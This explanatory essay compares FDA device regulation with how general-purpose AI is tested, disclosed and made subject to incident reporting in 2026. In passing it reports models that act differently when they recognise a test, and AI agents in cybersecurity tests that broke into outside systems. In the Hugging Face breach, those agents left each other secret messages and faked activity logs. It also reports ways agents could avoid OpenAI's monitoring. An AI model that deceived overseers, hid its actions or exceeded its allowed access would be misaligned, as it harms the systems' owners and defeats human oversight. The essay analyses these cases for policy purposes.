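Some generative tools reach patients without authorization. In an FDA pilot called TEMPO, companies can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization requirements. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. The FDA's device review also does not cover general chatbots, which many people ask about their health.

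### Testing a model without an intended use

Aidoc could measure the sensitivity of its aneurysm program because the intended-use statement specified the condition, patients and kind of scan. A general-purpose model has no such statement, so no single set of test cases represents its use.

Consumers use ChatGPT for many purposes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, classified a large sample of messages from consumer accounts. Of these, 10.2% involved tutoring or teaching, 5.7% involved health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and 4.2% involved computer programming. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so the health category would amount to roughly a billion a week.

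A model's average score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model answers 95% of school questions correctly but only 70% of questions about medicines. If nine in ten test questions are about school and the rest are about medicines, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. For someone who asks about both equally often, it is 82.5%. As with prevalence in a device test, readers need to know how the mix of questions in the test compares with actual use.

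The FDA regulates the product rather than the technology. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The same approach would work for many uses of general-purpose AI. A bank or school that builds a product on a language model could define the product's purpose and test it for that purpose, whatever the model's developer had already tested.

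Testing a product only for its intended use would not cover dangers that come from the model's general abilities. If a model can help an attacker break into computer networks, a good test of a tutoring product built on it would not reveal that. Developers therefore also test for uses they want to prevent. They need to define those uses as specifically as a device's intended use, including who the attacker is and what other tools the attacker has. Unlike in a sensitivity test, a low score may only mean that the testers did not find the best way to use the model.

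### When a new model relies on its predecessor's results

Predicate chains let evidence from an old device support a new one that does something different. AI developers can create a similar chain by testing one model thoroughly and treating the next as a small improvement.

Anthropic did this openly with Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its safety policy then required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. One threshold was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Another was six months of further training and similar improvements. In the addendum to its system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic stated that Opus 4.1 met neither threshold compared with Opus 4. Anthropic still ran a smaller set of tests.

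This rule has an advantage over an ordinary 510(k) comparison because it compares a new model with the last thoroughly tested one, not just the most recent one. If each release used twice the effective compute of the one before, the second release after that test would reach the fourfold threshold, even though neither step would alone. The FDA uses the same safeguard when it requires updates under a change control plan to be compared with the original device.

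The analogy fails when a new model gains an ability its predecessor lacked. A new version of an aneurysm program still looks for aneurysms, so the old test remains relevant. But a new release of a language model might be able to carry out a long cyberattack that the previous one couldn't, and the earlier test results would be of little use in assessing that risk. A small increase in computing power may produce a large gain in some abilities, so developers need to rerun tests for the most dangerous ones even when a release seems minor.

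Short gaps between AI model releases make full reassessment difficult. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 less than 11 weeks after Opus 4. By contrast, the typical predicate of an AI device authorized in 2024 had been on the market for 2.2 years, which gave users time to find faults.

### Benchmark scores and effects in use

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, so it resembles a device test on stored cases. Both are inexpensive ways to compare products, but they can't show whether people act on the output or benefit from it.

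OpenAI has evaluated its models for health care both on a benchmark and in clinics. For its 2025 benchmark HealthBench, physicians wrote scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, and an AI model graded the answers. The same year, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, studied a tool built on an OpenAI model that warned clinicians of possible errors during real consultations. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

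There was no statistically significant difference in how many patients reported feeling better. The study may have been too small to detect one, since most primary care patients recover anyway. Penda also had to coach clinicians to respond to the warnings, a need that HealthBench could not have revealed. The reduction in errors is good evidence for this tool in these clinics, but it doesn't show what happens when patients consult a chatbot by themselves.

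Developers release new models faster than trials of this kind can finish. The MASAI breast-screening trial took nearly five years from enrolling its first participant to reporting its results on interval cancers. A developer could reserve long trials for uses with serious consequences and use shorter tests to check whether later versions still behave similarly to the version in the trial.

Device testing also offers no guidance on models that recognize tests, because a program that reads scans has no way to behave well only during a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reported increased signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehavior became more common when Anthropic suppressed internal patterns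 associated with this recognition. Ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

More test questions would not solve this problem, just as more scans from one hospital do not correct for differences between hospitals. Shadow deployment might help because its inputs come from actual use, which makes the test harder to distinguish from real deployment. But if the model can take actions, testers would have to block or simulate the consequences, and the model might detect this.

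### Reading omissions in a system card

A system card serves some of the same purposes as a clearance summary, and its omissions are just as hard to interpret.

For example, the public record did not show how much computing power Anthropic used to train its Claude models, so outsiders made plausible estimates. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that these estimates had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

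An auditor can use the same kind of extraction form as for a device, but with different fields. Useful fields include the exact version tested, the tools the model could use, how hard testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, who ran each test, and whether the developer set a threshold in advance. If the card covers an early version of the model, the auditor should look for evidence that the released version behaves the same way.

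The comparison has two limits. FDA reviewers see a company's full submission, so they may have examined results that the public record omits. Readers of a system card cannot assume that anyone outside the company has done the same, although some developers now give outside evaluators access. However, anyone with access to a released model can test it directly, which is rarely possible with a device that needs hospital equipment and patient scans. Independent tests can therefore fill some gaps in a system card, but not those concerning training data or versions the developer uses only internally.

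### Whether advanced AI should need approval

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" would require developers to show evidence of safety before releasing their most capable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, studied the FDA's oversight of drugs and devices in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended that developers of high-risk foundation models be required to prove safety at several stages, that regulators be able to examine the evidence directly, and that industry fees fund the work. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, emphasized in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that control over market entry gives a regulator power to demand information. It also noted that the FDA requires companies to show that their products work, which AI companies rarely have to do.

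The FDA cleared nearly all the devices on its AI list through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require developers to prove that patients fare better. A law that created a demanding approval process for AI could end up with a similar shortcut, because developers release many versions and regulators have limited staff. The law's effect would depend heavily on which changes qualified for the shortcut.

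Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine when approval can work at all. They define approval regulation as a government license that depends on experiments meeting a minimum standard. They find a weak fit with advanced AI in four areas:

- **The product is hard to define.** A regulator would have to decide whether approval covers a model, a version of it with new tools, or a company's product built on it.
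- **The harms are uncertain.** A drug trial can count heart attacks, but no one can list every way a new model might cause harm or assign reliable probabilities.
- **Risks can spread.** Someone who never uses a model could still suffer from a cyberattack carried out with it.
- **Many parties are involved.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it into use.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a simple copy of the FDA would be a poor fit, but that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable. The FDA's discussion paper supports their concern, since the agency is still working out how to evaluate generative AI even in medical devices, where it has legal authority and specialist staff and the uses are defined.

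*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six AI governance arrangements and rates the FDA's accountability for AI devices "strong", partly because the agency publishes decision summaries and adverse event reports. That rating seems generous, given how few decision summaries the FDA publishes and how little the adverse event reports reveal about AI. Rost argues more convincingly that publishing more information will not restore oversight of an advanced model that behaves differently when tested. The ratings are one person's judgments, and Rost acknowledges that they can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

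In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licensing on other grounds. They argue that restricting who can develop powerful models would concentrate them in a few companies and make society more vulnerable if one fails. They would rather strengthen defenses against misuse and regulate particular uses. Their concern about concentration is reasonable, because large companies can afford approval more easily than small ones. But better defenses at hospitals and banks would not reveal what a new model can do before its release, so mandatory testing could still be useful without a licensing requirement.

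### What is proposed and what is in force

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined US legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside leading developers and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

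In some respects this plan goes further than device clearance, where the company normally runs the tests and the FDA reviews the results. It would also apply during training, before there is anything to sell. A wait of up to 90 days would give testers time to look for dangerous abilities, but not to measure slow effects on users. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei's company would be subject to the law and might benefit if smaller rivals struggled to comply. That possible benefit is a reason to examine who pays for the tests and who sets their standards, but it isn't evidence that the tests would be useless.

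Under binding European Union rules, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so these powers are closer to the FDA's authority over devices already on sale than to 510(k) clearance.

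Rules for general-purpose AI may also leave out testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The FDA, by contrast, has rules for studies that use unauthorized devices on patients. The gap could matter more for AI models, which can cause harm outside the laboratory during testing. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An approval requirement that applied only at the point of sale would not have covered those tests.

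## What device reports teach about monitoring general-purpose AI

Anthropic disclosed those four incidents voluntarily. California's reporting law did not cover them, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Legal duties to report AI incidents have applied for less than two years and have produced almost no public data, so no one can yet judge them by their results. Their design is easier to judge, because the FDA's device reports show which omissions make incident reports hard to use later.

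### Reporting duties in December 2026

| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force; the Commission can enforce it |
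| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | 72 hours | State oversight office | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
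| Federal law | No one | None | None | No one | No general duty |

Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month.

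California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines the four kinds of critical safety incident narrowly:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

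A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evades control. If someone stole a model's weights and no one got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as such.

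*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois copied this definition. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states have enacted incident-reporting laws. The FDA's reporting rules would apply to a chatbot only if it were a medical device. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but that provision is of little use until one exists.

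California's computing threshold may exclude important models. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below that. The law counts both the original training and later fine-tuning, so Kaplan's figures may not match the legal count. If they do match, a developer would not have to report an incident with one of those models to California, however serious it was. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high and probably covers more of them.

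### Who discovered the 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Other cases soon became public.

| Incident | Who made it public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
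| OpenAI agents allegedly took over a German website in May | Reuters, months later |
| Claude models entered outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic |
| A separate incident with a Claude model | UK government testers |
| A Meta model entered another company's systems | Meta disclosed it |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | Google confirmed it |

The Anthropic cases come from the company's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), and the Google case comes from a September 2026 report in The Indian Express. In at least three of the six rows, someone outside the developer made the incident public first. Readers can't use the table to rank the companies, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more to disclose, just as a conscientious device maker files more reports.

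It can't give a total either. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" without listing them. The Hugging Face breach alone could count as one incident, as about 700 counting each agent that took part, or as more than 17,000 counting each automated action that KQED reports. A reporting rule has to define what counts as one incident, or its totals will be as hard to compare as those for device recalls.

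At a hearing on 10 August, an official from Cal OES said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar, more tentative conclusion in July. No one had died or been injured, so the breach could qualify only as deception. That required the models to have deceived OpenAI outside a test designed to elicit deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet, and noted that the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

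Later evidence made deception seem more likely. In late August, the evaluator METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The breach might still not have met the catastrophe condition. But the official had given the state's view before this evidence was public, which supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism that a developer shouldn't have to know an incident's cause and significance before being required to report it.

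OpenAI allowed an outside investigation but limited its scope. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior weeks earlier, in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. OpenAI staff revealed further details at a security conference, Fortune (2026) reported. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

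### The device record as a design test

Six questions from the device record help to show what outsiders could learn from each reporting scheme.

| Question | FDA device reports | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a report include usage figures? | No | No | No |
| Does it identify the version? | Model, lot or serial number | Not required | Model, but not necessarily the exact version |
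| Can harm visible only in statistics trigger it? | Rarely | No | No, though a report can include related patterns |
| Can the cause be unknown? | Yes, if the device may have contributed | Partly; the report must give reasons why the incident qualifies | Yes, if the company reasonably suspects a link |
| Can users report? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through channels that companies publicize |
| Can outsiders analyze the data? | Yes, report by report | Only as anonymized totals, from 2027 | No |

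SB 53's most serious weakness is that it has no near-miss category. Device makers must report malfunctions that hurt no one but could cause serious harm if they happened again. Malfunctions made up about nine in ten of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied, and a rule limited to deaths and injuries would have missed them. The same test for AI would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, because a similar break-in at a hospital could be dangerous. New York's law has the same gap because it uses the same trigger.

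An SB 53 report also contains only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list what investigators would need after a breach like the one at Hugging Face, including what instructions the models had, how the developer detected the problem, how long that took, and whether there had been earlier signs. The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to. The EU's code is better here because companies that sign it agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and then a final report.

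The public can submit reports through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This matters because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does. But the agency must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

The public will see very little of this information. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 1 January 2027 Cal OES must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined data. If the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not qualify, the first summary may contain little. A low count would reflect what triggers a report more than how safe the systems are, as with a device that has no adverse event reports.

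### A worked record: wrong drug doses

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong drug dose in 1 of every 10,000 conversations about dosing. At 2 million such conversations a month, that is 200 errors. Most users would have no reason to doubt the answer. If 5% of those given a wrong dose found out, and a tenth of those told the company, it would receive one report a month on average, and none in about 37% of months. Babic and colleagues compare unreported device problems to crimes that are missing from arrest figures because the perpetrators were never caught.

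SB 53 would almost certainly not require the developer to report these errors, even if one of them killed someone. Each error harms one person, and bad medical advice is not among the kinds of conduct the law lists. The EU's rules would require the developer to report a death or serious injury, but only once it learned of the harm and suspected a link to the model.

To find the errors itself, the company would have to examine its conversation logs. If the error rate is *p*, the number of randomly chosen conversations that gives a 95% chance of including at least one error is

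*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.0001, *n* is about 30,000. At three minutes per conversation, a pharmacist would need 1,500 hours to review that many and might find only one error.

It would help if the company had a program compare every dose in the logs with the drug's official label. If the program flags 80% of the wrong doses and 1% of the correct ones, it will flag about 20,160 conversations a month, 160 of them with real errors. A pharmacist who checked a random 2,000 of the flagged conversations would find about 16 errors in 100 hours. From that sample, the company could estimate the monthly total at about 200 errors, with a 95% range of roughly 115 to 330.

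The estimate depends on knowing that the program catches 80% of errors. Checking that figure by sampling unflagged conversations would be inefficient, because only about one in 49,500 would contain an error. It would take less work to plant known errors in test conversations and count how many the program flags, though it may catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

User reports are still useful because they show where to look. Suppose a parent learns from a pharmacist that the chatbot confused two strengths of a children's liquid medicine, and reports it. If all 200 errors come from 4,000 conversations about such medicines, 5% of those conversations contain an error, and a random sample of about 60 would have a 95% chance of including one. One good report could therefore reduce the sample needed from 30,000 conversations to about 60.

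The company could then file a record like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First report | 3 March: a pharmacist corrected a dose from the chatbot |
| Product and version | Consumer app; exact model version, system instructions and tools, with the dates of use |
| Error | Dose above the maximum on the drug's label |
| Relevant use | 2 million conversations about dosing in March |
| Errors found | 1 from a user; 16 among 2,000 flagged conversations |
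| Estimated errors | About 200 in March (95% range 115 to 330) |
| Harm | Avoided in one case; unknown in the others |
| Was the AI involved? | Yes; the wrong dose is in the logs |
| Cause | Unknown; possibly confusion between two strengths of liquid medicine |
| Limits of the search | The program caught 80% of planted errors |
| Action | Warning added for liquid medicines; new sample due in May |

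The record lists the errors found separately from the estimated total, so a reader can't mistake 17 known errors for the full number. If the company updated the model halfway through March, it should give figures for each version.

Most of the harm should be recorded as "unknown," because logs show what the chatbot advised but not what the user took. Poison centers could help by asking callers where they got the dose. Some harm may also come from correct answers. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that reports risk as log odds, which most people can't convert into a probability. A chatbot might correctly recommend 5 milligrams of a medicine, and a parent might measure out 5 milliliters. Reviewers who checked the logs only for wrong doses would miss that error.

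A law could require a report when either the estimated number of dangerous errors or the error rate passes a set limit. With only a rate limit, 200 errors a month could go unreported because they occurred at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A small product that gives a wrong dose in 50 of 1,000 conversations could also escape reporting if the law limited only the total. Developers could send these figures every quarter, the interval Babic and colleagues propose for updates on AI devices.

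### Evaluators inside AI developers

Self-reporting depends on a developer noticing a problem and deciding to disclose it. In late 2026, two developers gave outsiders access that could reduce that dependence.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in "An update on independent evaluators", that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

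In November, OpenAI announced in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" that it had agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators can find weaknesses that no incident report would contain. In October, METR published results from a three-week test it ran with Redwood Research of how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. The researchers found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A hospital's device committee rarely gets comparable access to a manufacturer.

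But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the authority of embedded evaluators. Examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't end its examination. METR is a nonprofit that has access because the developers agreed to it. Rost uses a definition of accountability with three parts: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can demand reasons, and that body can impose consequences. Embedded evaluators help mainly with observation. They may also avoid criticism for fear of losing future access, although METR's publication of the monitoring gaps suggests that this hasn't silenced it.

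The scope of an evaluation is as important as the right to publish. Investigators who are free to publish all their findings still can't report on events outside the period they were allowed to examine. An auditor should record who chose the scope, which systems and dates it excluded, what the developer redacted, and whether the developer asked for a delay.

California may make some outside checks mandatory. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits. The state has since passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In November 2026, state officials recommended going further, with mandatory independent testing, broader incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The legislature would have to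 turn these recommendations into law.

### Confidentiality, privacy, cost and low-value reports

Developers have good reasons to keep some details confidential. A report on a break-in may describe a software flaw that other attackers could use, and one on a model's training may reveal trade secrets. SB 53 protects these details by keeping individual reports from the public. The FDA publishes individual device reports but generally withholds the hospital's name. A state could also release AI reports in part, publishing the product, version, type of event and usage figures quickly, and the narrative once the developer has fixed the flaw.

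Confidentiality can also keep information from officials who need it. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing companies' assessments of their internal AI use, even though federal agencies would take the lead on a threat to national security. They add that the EU AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Without such agreements, European officials could learn of a dangerous incident at a US company before the US government does.

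Privacy is a harder problem in the dosing example, because the logs contain people's questions about their health. The company could remove names and let staff read only flagged conversations. But it would have to keep the patient's age, weight and other drugs, because a pharmacist needs them to judge a dose. A law could limit who reads the sample and how long the company keeps it, and allow only totals to leave the company.

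A short incident report takes little work, but investigations and log reviews take more. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a brief notice at first and a full report after they have dealt with the emergency, and cover routine matters in periodic reports. They also warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, companies have a reason to assess less. Log reviews raise the same problem, because a developer that doesn't look for dosing errors has none to report. A law would therefore need to set a minimum sample of logs to review as well as a trigger for reporting.

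A broad trigger could also flood an agency with trivial reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The concern is reasonable, since many reports on AI devices contain little information about the AI. But avoiding trivial reports doesn't require a trigger so narrow that it misses the Hugging Face breach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California still has to make.

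A workable system would require individual reports within days for deaths, serious injuries and break-ins, and quarterly totals for more common errors such as wrong doses. Device makers often miscounted the events covered by their summary reports to the FDA, so a form for AI incidents should make the number of events a required field.
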